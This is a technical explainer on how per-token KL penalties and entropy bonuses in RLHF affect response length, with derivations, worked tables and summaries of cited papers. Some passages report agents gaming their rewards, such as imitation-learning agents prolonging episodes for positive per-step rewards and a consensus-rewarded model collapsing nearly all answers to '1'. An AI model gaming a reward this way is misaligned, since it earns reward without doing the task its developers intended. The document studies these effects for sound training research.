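# KL penalties and entropy bonuses as per-token rewards in RLHF, and their effect on response length

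## The rewards a language model receives at each token in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They collect comparisons in which people pick the best of several answers, and they train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model in training is called the policy, written π. The KL penalty lowers the reward when the policy departs from a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.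 Most RLHF implementations use such a penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The reward model scores a response once, when it is finished. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so its total depends partly on how many tokens the policy writes. Some developers also add an entropy bonus at each token, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Either term can create a length incentive, meaning that making a response longer or shorter changes the expected total reward even when its quality stays the same.

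### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model is the policy, which gives a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Adding that token to the text produces the next state. The episode ends when the policy draws the stop token, often called EOS, or when the response reaches the length cap the developers set.

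At every position, a language model samples either the stop token or another token from its vocabulary, so the length of a response results from these draws and not from a separate decision. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding the intermediate steps of a model's work, explains how training updates affect length. Raising the probability of an ordinary token at a position where the model might have stopped lowers the relative probability of the stop token, while raising the probability of the stop token shortens responses. A complete response of T tokens contains T − 1 ordinary tokens and one stop token.

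### The standard per-token reward

Write x for the prompt and y_t for the token at position t. The log-ratio of that token is

ℓ_t = log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens).

It is positive when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The usual reward in PPO (proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind the early RLHF work) is then

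r_t = −β ℓ_t for every token before the last,

r_T = −β ℓ_T + s(x, y) for the last token,

where s(x, y) is the reward model's score for the whole response and β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty against the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general textbook, describes the same arrangement, with the score at the end of the completion and the penalty spread across the tokens. (Two other per-token estimates of the divergence, known as k2 and k3, behave differently.)

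Adding the rewards up gives a familiar formula. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the full response, and the total is

R(x, y) = s(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Papers often print only this second form, which hides the fact that the penalty has as many terms as the response has tokens.

The tokenizer determines what counts as one term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the string "2024" can take one to four tokens, and warns that rare words carry a higher total penalty because they split into more pieces. That is probably too strong as a general rule. The pieces after the first are largely deterministic, as the guide also notes, and when both models give a piece a probability close to 1, its log-ratio is close to zero and it adds almost nothing to the penalty.

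### Return, reward-to-go, baseline and advantage

The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode. Many reinforcement-learning problems multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ below 1, so that they count for less, but the early RLHF papers set γ = 1, so a reward counts the same at every position. Reward-to-go is the sum of rewards from a given token to the end of the response. It is the natural quantity for judging a token, because the choice of the third token, for example, cannot change the rewards at the first two.

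A baseline is a prediction of the reward-to-go, made before the policy draws the token. In PPO it comes from a separate value function, which learns to predict it from the state. The advantage is the reward-to-go minus the baseline, and the update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the token drawn leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy. (PPO implementations commonly smooth the estimate with a method called generalised advantage estimation, which reduces to this plain subtraction when its smoothing parameter and γ both equal 1.)

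Here is the whole calculation for a four-token answer to a question about the capital of France. The inputs are invented. β is 0.1, the reward model's score is 1.00, and the log-ratios and baselines are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token | Log-ratio | KL reward | Score | Token reward | Reward-to-go | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | +0.5 | −0.05 | | −0.05 | 0.87 | 0.80 | +0.07 |
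| is | −0.2 | +0.02 | | +0.02 | 0.92 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| Paris | +0.9 | −0.09 | | −0.09 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| stop token | +0.1 | −0.01 | 1.00 | +0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | +0.04 |

The log-ratios sum to 1.3, so the return is 1.00 − 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.87, which matches the first entry under reward-to-go. The log-ratio of +0.9 on "Paris" means the policy gives the word about two and a half times the probability that the reference model does. The resulting penalty of 0.09 helps pull the reward-to-go below the baseline, so the update makes "Paris" slightly less likely here even though the response as a whole did better than the value function predicted. The word "is" had a negative log-ratio, so the KL term gave the policy a positive reward for writing it.

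The stop token's reward-to-go is 0.99, not 0.87, because it excludes the penalties on earlier tokens. The policy has already incurred those penalties when it decides whether to stop, so they don't affect the decision. It depends on how the score available now compares with the score available later and the KL terms still to come.

This detail disappears if one treats the response as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes its setup as a bandit environment that presents a prompt, takes in a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Yet the paper applies the KL penalty at each token. With γ = 1, the single-action and per-token descriptions give the same return but differ in which part of it each token gets credit for.

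### Why developers added the penalty

According to Lambert, researchers first used this type of KL penalty on dialogue agents, before large language models became popular. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to the fine-tuning of pretrained language models and gave three reasons for it. First, the penalty works like an entropy bonus. Second, it keeps the policy in the range of text where the reward model is still valid. Third, it was part of the task itself in the paper's style experiments, where the policy continued a book passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that without such a constraint, a policy that optimised a sentiment score would produce incoherent continuations.

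Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the first two reasons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They wrote that the KL penalty encourages exploration and deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", and that it stops the policy from learning outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason for adding the penalty, which was "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". None of these reasons concerns response length.

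In the first of these papers, response length could vary little anyway. Ziegler and colleagues had the policy write exactly 24 tokens in the style tasks, and gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Summaries could be up to 75 tokens long, and received the same −1 if they had no line break between tokens 55 and 75.

Stiennon and colleagues let the episode end at the stop token, but they defined the task as writing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens and kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. The trained policies still drifted towards longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length differences explained about a third of the gap in human preference between the RLHF policy and the supervised one. So a KL penalty in the reward did not prevent lengthening, though the result does not separate the penalty's effect on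 length from that of the reward model, which may have favoured fuller summaries.

The InstructGPT work moved to open-ended requests. Of the prompts that customers had sent, 45.6% were for generation and 11.2% for brainstorming, and the description of the reinforcement-learning step mentions no window for response length. A poem or a list of ideas has no natural stopping point at token 48, so the policy can substantially change the number of penalty terms by writing a shorter or longer response.

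### What per-step rewards do when the agent can end the episode

Reinforcement-learning researchers had encountered this problem outside language. When an agent can choose when an episode ends, the sign of the per-step reward matters even if the reward carries no information about the task. A positive reward at every step encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while a negative one encourages it to finish early.

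*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes termination as entry into an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever and, under the usual convention, receives zero reward. Continuing is therefore better than stopping only if the expected total of the further rewards is above zero. The same is true for a language model, since it receives no KL penalty or entropy bonus after the stop token.

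Kostrikov and colleagues studied imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a given reward. In a common method called GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. The agent's reward is a function of D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert. Two popular choices are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

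Their example has three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and from there to the goal. An agent could step back from the second state to the first, then repeat the expert's route. With γ = 0.99, this detour earns less than the direct route only if the reward for the first step is below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. Their fully trained discriminator would give rewards of roughly 0.3 for the first step and 0.477 for reaching the goal, so the detour would earn a total discounted reward of about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the direct route. Their inequality also implies that in RLHF with γ = 1, the threshold is zero, so any positive reward on the repeated step makes the detour earn more than the direct route.

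In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the example into two diagnostic tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of ten steps, or end the episode early by moving to a third state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. With one reward per move, leaving as fast as possible takes two moves and gives a total of +2 or −2, while staying to the limit gives +10 or −10. They trained agents with three existing implementations of GAIL. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, so they were prolonging episodes. The third showed the reverse pattern. Anyone who tested one of these implementations on only one task could have mistaken a length bias for skill or a lack of skill.

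In the same tests, Freire and colleagues also ran a method closer to RLHF, which learns its reward from preference comparisons. The implementation compared segments of equal length, and every step in these tasks carries the same true reward, so the comparisons contained nothing to learn from and the reward network kept its random starting values. Depending on those values, some runs reached expert performance and others did no better than chance.

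Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) measured episode length directly in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, and named the two effects survival bias and termination bias. They trained agents on five small grid worlds. With the always-positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in all five, and the agents almost never completed the task. The always-negative reward ended episodes sooner, which helped where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. In an empty room with a goal square, agents solved the task every time with a constant negative reward from a discriminator that had never seen the expert.

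The same constant did badly where there were several exits. In one world, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. The agent went to the nearest door. Jena and colleagues give its success rate as 25% in their text and 38% in their table of results; either way, it mostly left by the wrong door. A trained negative reward succeeded 93% of the time, so an informative signal can largely outweigh the bias.

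An always-positive reward can make staying alive worthwhile without teaching the agent its task. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward functions on six simulated control tasks such as walking and hopping. The always-positive logarithmic reward came close to expert returns or exceeded them in all six, and the always-negative one scored near zero in four. This fits the account above, since an episode ends when the walker falls over. The two exceptions, HalfCheetah and Reacher, are tasks whose standard versions never end early. But another always-positive reward, which gave at least 1 for every move however unlike the expert's, failed outright on the four-legged Ant. Wang suspects that rewarding poor moves so highly damages the early stages of learning.

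The KL term in RLHF is neither always positive nor always negative, because a single log-ratio can have either sign. In the worked example, three tokens received a negative reward and one received +0.02. Imitation learning also has a reward that can take both signs, log D − log(1 − D). Jena and colleagues found that agents trained with it completed their tasks most reliably, in episodes only slightly longer than under the negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that early in training, when the discriminator can easily spot the agent's moves, this reward is mostly negative, and agents commonly learn to finish early to avoid it. The reward therefore still affected episode length, and its effect depended on which sign prevailed over the steps the agent could add or skip.

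For a language model, those steps are the tokens between stopping now and stopping later. If the reward model would give the same score at either point, the KL term favours the ending with the smaller expected sum of log-ratios. Determining which ending that is requires averaging over the continuations the policy would write, because no single token is enough to tell.

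## Whether the KL penalty favours short or long responses

Two arguments about the KL penalty and response length seem to contradict each other. The first is that the policy receives a penalty, on average, at every token where it differs from the reference model, so a longer response has a larger total penalty. The second is that under the policy that exactly maximises the expected reward, two responses with the same score have the same total penalty, even if one is eight times as long as the other.

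Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different policies. The argument about the per-token penalty applies to a policy that is still in training, or one that can't change its style in one place without changing it everywhere. The result about the optimum applies to a policy that has finished learning and can set each token's probability separately. Both assume the standard per-token reward, which includes the penalty and sums it over the response instead of averaging it.

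### The expected cost of another token

Write h for the prompt plus the text so far. Averaging the log-ratio over all the tokens the policy might draw next gives

D(h) = Σ π(a | h) log [π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)], summed over tokens a,

which is the KL divergence from policy to reference at that position. It is never negative. For any positive number u, log u ≤ u − 1. Putting u = π_ref/π and averaging over the policy's draws shows that −D(h) is at most the sum of the reference probabilities minus the sum of the policy's, which is 1 − 1 = 0. D(h) equals zero only when the two distributions agree.

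Single log-ratios can still be negative, as in the four-token answer about Paris. Suppose only two words are possible, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Their log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92. The policy draws the second word only a fifth of the time, so the average log-ratio is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. Probabilities sum to one, so a policy can only make some tokens more likely by making others less likely, and it then draws the first group more often than the reference would.

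Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that, without discounting, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each position. Their version of the reward uses the full divergence D(h) as the penalty at each step, instead of the log-ratio of the sampled token. The average penalty is the same, but the penalty at any single step is never negative.

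The expected remaining penalty is therefore β times the sum of the divergences at the remaining positions. In a hypothetical case where D(h) is 0.02 nats at every position (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural) and β is 0.05, the penalty averages 0.001 per token, or 0.05 for 50 tokens and 0.40 for 400. The longer response must score 0.35 higher to offset its larger penalty. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in scores. A difference of 0.35 corresponds to a predicted 59% probability that people prefer the longer response. In this case, the penalty would therefore cancel a slight preference for the longer response but not a strong one.

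Individual responses vary widely around these averages. When two distributions are close, the variance of the log-ratio is roughly twice the divergence, and its deviations from the average are uncorrelated from token to token. At 0.02 nats per token, the total log-ratio therefore averages 8 nats with a standard deviation of 4 for a 400-token response, and 1 nat with a standard deviation of 1.4 for a 50-token response. If the totals are roughly normal, about a quarter of the 50-token responses have a negative total, compared with about 2% of the 400-token ones. Healthy training can therefore produce many short responses with negative KL, but an average over many responses that stays below zero indicates a problem, usually faulty sampling.

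### Long spans and single decisions

The stop token adds only one log-ratio to the penalty, but sampling it avoids the penalties on all further tokens. Suppose the reference model gives the stop token a probability of 2% at some position. A policy that stops there almost every time incurs a single penalty of log 50, or about 3.9 nats. If further tokens average 0.02 nats each, that equals the penalty on about 196 of them.

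Smaller shifts towards stopping add much less KL relative to the amount they avoid. Raising the stop probability from 2% to 4% adds about 0.008 nats on average. If the response would otherwise run for another 100 tokens and add 2 nats, the extra 2% chance of stopping avoids 0.04 nats on average. So when stopping wouldn't change the score, the KL term favours some shift towards it even if the continuation would be fairly short, as long as the policy would keep diverging from the reference model.

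*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that attempt a problem and then either stop or try again. It splits the policy's log-probability into the attempts and the decisions that follow them. An attempt of L tokens contributes L log-ratios, while the decision after it contributes one. If every token departs from the reference by a similar amount, the immediate penalty on the attempt is about L times the penalty on the decision. The paper calls this unbalanced gradient attribution and concludes that the penalty heavily constrains how the model writes its attempts but leaves its decisions about when to stop relatively free.

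That conclusion covers only immediate penalties. In the paper's equations, the value of a decision also includes the expected penalties on whatever follows. Deciding to try again therefore adds the expected KL penalty for the whole next attempt, while deciding to stop adds nothing. So although the immediate penalty does little to hold the stop probability near its reference value, the expected penalty on the next attempt pushes that probability up.

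The paper's experiments don't show how strong this push is. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiplication. On products of a three-digit and a six-digit number, the version trained with reinforcement learning was right 90% of the time, against 49% for a version fine-tuned on solutions that included corrections. On harder problems, the reinforcement-learning version still rejected 40 to 60% of its wrong first answers, while the fine-tuned version almost stopped rejecting its own. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning improves the decision to retry. But the experiments compare two training methods and don't measure how much of the KL penalty fell on attempts and how much on decisions.

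Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, apply similar reasoning to the final answer instead of the stop token. They study training without known correct answers, where a response earns a reward if its final answer agrees with most of the other samples. Changing a fixed fraction of the reasoning tokens by at least some minimum amount adds a KL penalty that grows at least linearly with the length of the reasoning, while changing only the answer adds a few terms. They argue that the policy will therefore earn the reward by shifting its answer tokens. In one run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, nearly all answers became "1", which was correct for about 2.4% of the problems.

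The collapse fits the argument, but a reward for agreement would encourage it even without a KL penalty, so we can't tell from this run how much the penalty contributed. Ye and colleagues also put the KL term in the loss and use the k3 estimate, which is never negative for any token. Their penalty therefore accumulates in every sample, whereas the sum of plain log-ratios accumulates only on average.

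Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, warned that combining a KL penalty at each token with a score given only at the end could distract training from improving the score, especially early in a response, where each choice affects all the later ones. This could happen because early tokens have the most penalties after them. With the numbers above, the future penalty for the first token of a 400-token response averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A good baseline subtracts the predictable 0.40 but leaves most of the variation. If the scores of different responses to a prompt vary by less than 0.20, the penalty adds more noise to the first token's advantage than the scores add signal.

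Yang and colleagues found that learning from delayed scores gets harder as the text gets longer. They trained a small model to write prompts for a sentiment classifier, using a learned reward for each token, and compared it with RLPrompt, an earlier method that uses delayed feedback with a KL penalty. With 5-token prompts, the classifier's accuracy was 92.6% for their method and 90.5% for RLPrompt. With 20-token prompts, it was 80.9% and 65.2%. Both methods used default settings and a fixed prompt length, so the gap reflects how hard the task is to learn rather than any tendency of the policy to stop early. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the delayed score.

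### The optimum and its equal totals

Now take all the complete responses to a prompt x, each including its stop token, and look for the policy with the highest expected return. Define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(s(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x), with c(x) = β log Z(x).

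Substitute this for the score in the expected return of any policy π. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

expected return = c(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π*, often called the Gibbs policy, is the unique optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves the same result in a more general form. Its reference model is the one that generated the training samples instead of a frozen fine-tuned one, but the algebra is identical.

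In terms of token log-ratios, the optimum satisfies

β (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T) = s(x, y) − c(x).

The right-hand side depends on the response only through its score, so two responses to the same prompt with equal scores have the same total log-ratio, whatever their lengths. If that total is 2 nats, a 50-token response averages 0.04 nats per token and a 400-token response averages 0.005. At the optimum, subtracting the penalty from the score leaves the same return, c(x), for every response to a prompt, so favouring shorter or longer responses would not increase the policy's expected return.

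Average length can still move a long way from the reference model's. Under π*, the probability of a given length is proportional to its probability under the reference times the average of exp(s/β) over the reference's responses of that length. If longer responses score higher, the optimal policy writes more of them. The spread of the scores also matters, because the average is over exponentials. Suppose the reference writes short and long responses equally often, the short ones all score 1.0, half the long ones score 0.9 and half score 1.1, and β is 0.1. Both lengths average 1.0, but the optimal policy writes a long response 61% of the time. Compared with the reference, it writes the higher-scoring long responses more often and the lower-scoring ones less often, and the increase is larger than the decrease. The score distribution and β together cause this shift, even though the penalty favours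 neither length when scores are equal.

The expected cost per token is still there at the optimum. Brown and colleagues' work gives a token-by-token version of the identity that helps explain why it no longer favours stopping. In the notation used here, it is

β log [π*(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)] = Q(h, a) − V(h).

V(h) is the expected return from h onwards, with the remaining penalties subtracted. Q(h, a) is the expected return after the policy writes token a, leaving out the penalty on a itself. For an ordinary token in plain text, Q(h, a) is the value V of the text with a added. For the stop token, it is the score the response would get by ending there. A token's log-ratio is therefore far from zero only if the token substantially changes the response's expected return.

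An unrestricted policy can always copy the reference model for the rest of a response, which incurs no further KL penalty, so V(h) is at least as high as the average score the reference would get by continuing from h. The optimal policy departs from the reference only where doing so raises the expected score by more than the added penalty. More remaining tokens give it more chances to make such departures and never force it to make one where the penalty exceeds the gain.

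### A style change that affects every token

A language model uses the same weights to compute every token's probability in every context, so an update that makes the first sentence of an answer more cheerful can make the rest more cheerful too. If such side effects keep the policy π from matching the optimal policy π*, the expected return falls short of its maximum by β KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence is an expected sum over positions, so every position where the policy fails to match π* adds to the shortfall, and a shorter response has fewer positions where this can happen.

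In an invented example, a prompt allows a 50-token answer or a 400-token one, and the reference model writes each half the time. It opens either answer cheerfully 10% of the time. A cheerful opening scores 1, a neutral one scores 0, and nothing else affects the score. With β at 0.05, an unrestricted policy opens cheerfully almost every time and matches the reference model everywhere else. Its total log-ratio is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, for either answer. A policy whose style shift is shared across tokens opens the same way, but the shift also changes the rest of the text and adds an average of 0.02 nats per token to the log-ratio.

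| | 50 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log-ratio from the opening | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Extra log-ratio from the shared shift | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Return, unrestricted policy | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| Return, shared shift | 0.835 | 0.485 |
| Best share of responses, unrestricted policy | 50% | 50% |
| Best share of responses, shared shift | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The returns in the table leave out the cost of changing how often the policy picks each length, but the best shares include it. For the unrestricted policy, the best share of long answers is 50%, the same as the reference model's. For the policy with the shared shift, the best odds of a long answer are exp(−7), because a long answer costs 7 nats more than a short one. β cancels out of these odds because it multiplies both the cost of the style shift and the cost of changing the length choice, but it still affects them indirectly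 by determining how large a style shift is worth making. The result is very sensitive to the size of the spillover. At 0.002 nats per token instead of 0.02, the best share of long answers is 33%.

The example assumes that the spillover is permanent. In a real network, further training might confine the cheerful style to the opening, and the incentive to shorten would then fade. Until then, the penalty favours earlier stopping. Raising the stop probability is probably easier to learn than separating the style of the opening from the style of the rest, though the theory here doesn't establish how fast either happens.

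When training starts, the policy is an exact copy of the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and a small change in any token's probability leaves the expected KL unchanged to first order. The KL penalty therefore favours neither short nor long responses until the policy has moved away from the reference. If responses change length in the first few updates, the cause is probably something else.

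Even a policy with no shared parameters can fall short of the optimum after a single update. Zhang considers an update that multiplies each token's probability by exp(advantage/β), using advantages from the model that generated the samples, and then rescales the probabilities at each position to sum to one. Zhang notes that the product of the updated token probabilities is the optimal response distribution only if the rescaling terms add up to the same total for every response.

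Zhang's formulas also imply which responses gain less. Suppose plain text with a single score at the end. Adding up the updated log-ratios along a response gives

β (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T) = s(x, y) − average score for the prompt − sum of the rescaling terms.

Each rescaling term is β times a KL divergence, so it is never negative. If two responses have equal scores, the one whose terms have the larger sum gains less probability. A position adds a lot to the sum when the choice of token there strongly affects the expected score. Longer responses often contain more such positions, but a long response may not contain more if its outcome is clear from the first sentence. The log-ratios in this formula compare the updated policy with the sampling model, not with a frozen supervised model.

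### The reference's likelihood and the policy's entropy

The penalty on each token has two parts:

−β ℓ_t = β log π_ref(y_t | h) − β log π(y_t | h).

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the π_ref term lowers the return with each extra token, and lowers it most for tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. The π term raises the return with each extra token, on average by β times the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution. In this sense, as Ziegler and colleagues said, the penalty works like an entropy bonus.

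In the two-word example, the reference gives both words a probability of 0.5, so −log π_ref is 0.69 whichever word the policy draws. Subtracting the policy's entropy of 0.50 nats gives the same divergence as before, 0.19. On average, the two parts cancel fully only when the policy equals the reference.

Over a long response, the reference and entropy parts of the KL penalty are each far larger than the difference between them. Suppose a policy's entropy averages 1.50 nats per token, and −log π_ref averages 1.52 for the tokens it samples. With β at 0.05, the reference part subtracts 30.4 from the return of a 400-token response and the entropy part adds 30.0, for a net penalty of 0.40. Rescaling either part by 2% changes the return by about 0.6, more than the whole KL penalty. An entropy bonus adds only to the entropy part, so it can affect length more than the penalty does, even with a small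 coefficient.

The choice of reference can change the balance just as much. Yang and colleagues mention methods that penalise divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary instead of from a fine-tuned model. That divergence equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the policy's entropy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logarithm is 11.5, so if entropy is 1.5 nats and β is 0.05, each token is penalised by 0.50. A plain entropy bonus with the same coefficient would add 0.075 per token. The two rewards differ only by a constant per token, which doesn't affect which policy is best when the number of tokens is fixed. When the policy chooses its own length, the constant determines whether it gains by stopping or by continuing.

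### Divergence at early and late positions

The calculations with 0.02 nats per token assume that the policy departs from the reference equally at all positions. But in *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that the divergence was high in the early tokens and much lower later, on a plot that runs to 500 tokens. They compared a Llama 3 model trained with DPO (direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model) with the supervised model it started from. For 1,000 instructions, they estimated the divergence at each position by sampling 1,000 next tokens from the DPO model.

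The token-by-token identity offers an explanation. If the opening of a response largely determines its quality, later tokens barely change the expected return, and the optimal policy stays close to the reference on them. Qi and colleagues found some support for that premise. They trained reward models on responses cut to their first 40% and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. With one training dataset, accuracy was 76.35%, compared with 75.85% after training on full responses. With another, it fell from 73.91% to 71.94%. Keeping only the first 25% lowered the two figures to 69.92% and 63.55%, so the opening contains much of the information but not all. When the result comes at the end, as in a calculation, the divergence may well be concentrated there instead.

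Qi and colleagues also compared two ways of generating text that resemble the two policies in the table. The first, their baseline, blended the DPO and supervised models at every token. The second used the DPO model for the first part of the response and the supervised model for the rest. For the same total KL, the second method produced a higher reward. Because the experiment involved no further training, it shows that confining the change to the opening can give more reward for the same KL, but not that PPO would learn to do this.

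A policy trained with PPO could have a different profile from this DPO model, since DPO doesn't subtract a penalty from the reward of each sampled token. With either method, a fall in the curve of divergence by position may partly reflect which prompts lead to long responses, because only long responses reach the late positions.

The effect on length depends heavily on how the divergence changes with token position. Suppose it is 0.2 nats per token for the first 30 tokens and 0.002 after that. A 400-token response then has an expected total of 6.74 nats, or about 0.017 per token. With β at 0.05, using that average to estimate the added penalty for going from 50 to 400 tokens gives 0.29. The actual added penalty is 350 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.035, about an eighth as much. To estimate the length incentive, an auditor needs the divergence at positions after the response could reasonably have ended.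 The average over all tokens can be badly misleading.

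## Putting the KL term in the reward or in the loss

In the calculations so far, the KL penalty is part of the reward, and the training code treats it as a fixed number, like the reward model's score. Many newer training programs instead add a KL estimate to the loss and follow its gradient. Two runs can use the same β and log-ratios, and log the same KL, but differ in where they put the penalty. Only a penalty in the reward gives the stop token credit for the later penalties it avoids.

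### The two parts of the KL gradient

Write L(y) for the sum of the log-ratios ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T over a response. The KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses is the average of L(y) under the policy:

KL = Σ π(y | x) L(y), summed over responses y.

The policy's parameters enter this formula twice, because they determine how likely each response is and also what its log-ratios are. The product rule gives

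∇KL = Σ L(y) ∇π(y | x) + Σ π(y | x) ∇L(y).

The reference model is frozen, so ∇L(y) is ∇log π(y | x). Multiplying that by π(y | x) gives ∇π(y | x), so the second sum is the gradient of the total probability of all responses. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

To split the first sum by token, write g_t for ∇log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens), the direction in parameter space that makes the token drawn at position t more likely. Then

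∇KL = E[ Σ_t g_t (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T) ],

where E is the average over responses drawn from the policy. Log-ratios from before position t drop out, because g_t averages to zero over the tokens the policy might draw there and the earlier log-ratios don't depend on that draw. This leaves

∇KL = E[ Σ_t g_t ℓ_t ] + E[ Σ_t g_t (ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) ].

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) splits the gradient into the same two terms. The first, the local part, is the gradient of the divergence D(h) at each position with the text so far held fixed. Following it makes each next-token distribution more like the reference model's. The second, the later part, credits each token with the log-ratios that come after it. The KL penalty's whole length incentive is in the later part, because no log-ratios come after the stop token.

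When the penalty is in the reward, training follows both parts, because the update multiplies g_t by a reward-to-go that includes the later penalties. When the penalty is in the loss, training follows the local part at best, because differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed and ignores how each token changes the text that follows. A longer response adds terms to the loss and raises its value, but nothing in the gradient discourages the policy from continuing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that differentiating the penalty token by token omits the later part for a broad family of divergences, so switching among them wouldn't restore it.

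### A single decision about stopping

Suppose a response could end at a position where the policy and the reference model both give the stop token a probability of 0.1. If the policy continues, the rest of the response adds an average of 2 nats to the total log-ratio. The score is the same whether the response stops or continues, and β is 0.05.

With KL in the reward, stopping incurs no further penalty and continuing incurs a penalty of 0.10. The decision itself has a log-ratio of zero, since both models give each option the same probability. The policy stops with probability 0.1, so the average KL reward is 0.9 × (−0.10) = −0.09. A good baseline subtracts this average, which gives stopping an advantage of +0.09 and continuing an advantage of −0.01. Both kinds of sample therefore push the policy towards stopping.

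With KL in the loss, the divergence at this position is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. The KL term therefore doesn't change response length, even though continuing the response would add 0.10 to the loss.

The push towards stopping doesn't last forever. As the stop probability rises, the stop token's log-ratio becomes positive and the local part pushes back. If the continuation still costs 2 nats, the two forces balance when the policy stops 45% of the time. (At the Gibbs optimum, responses with equal scores have equal total log-ratios, so the policy faces this particular choice only before it gets there.)

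Now suppose the reward model scores the longer response 0.10 higher. With KL in the reward, the extra score exactly offsets the penalty and the stop probability stays at 10%. With KL in the loss, only the pull back towards the reference model's stop probability opposes the extra score. If training follows the exact local part, the stop probability settles at about 1.5%. A developer who moves the penalty from the reward to the loss and keeps β the same can therefore get longer responses without changing the reward model.

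### Three estimators in two places

Computing D(h) exactly requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, so most training code estimates it from the one token the policy drew. Developers mostly choose among three estimators that John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, described in a blog post. With r = π_ref/π for the sampled token, they are

k1 = −log r, which is the log-ratio,

k2 = ½ (log r)²,

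k3 = r − 1 − log r.

When tokens are sampled from the policy, k1 averages exactly D(h), and so does k3 because r averages 1. The average of k2 is only close to D(h). k2 and k3 are never negative, and k3 usually varies less than k1, which makes k3 popular for monitoring.

An estimator can have the right average without having the right gradient. In the earlier two-word example, the reference gives each word a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The estimators then take these values:

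| Estimator | Word the policy overuses (0.8) | Word the policy underuses (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | +0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| k2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| k3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

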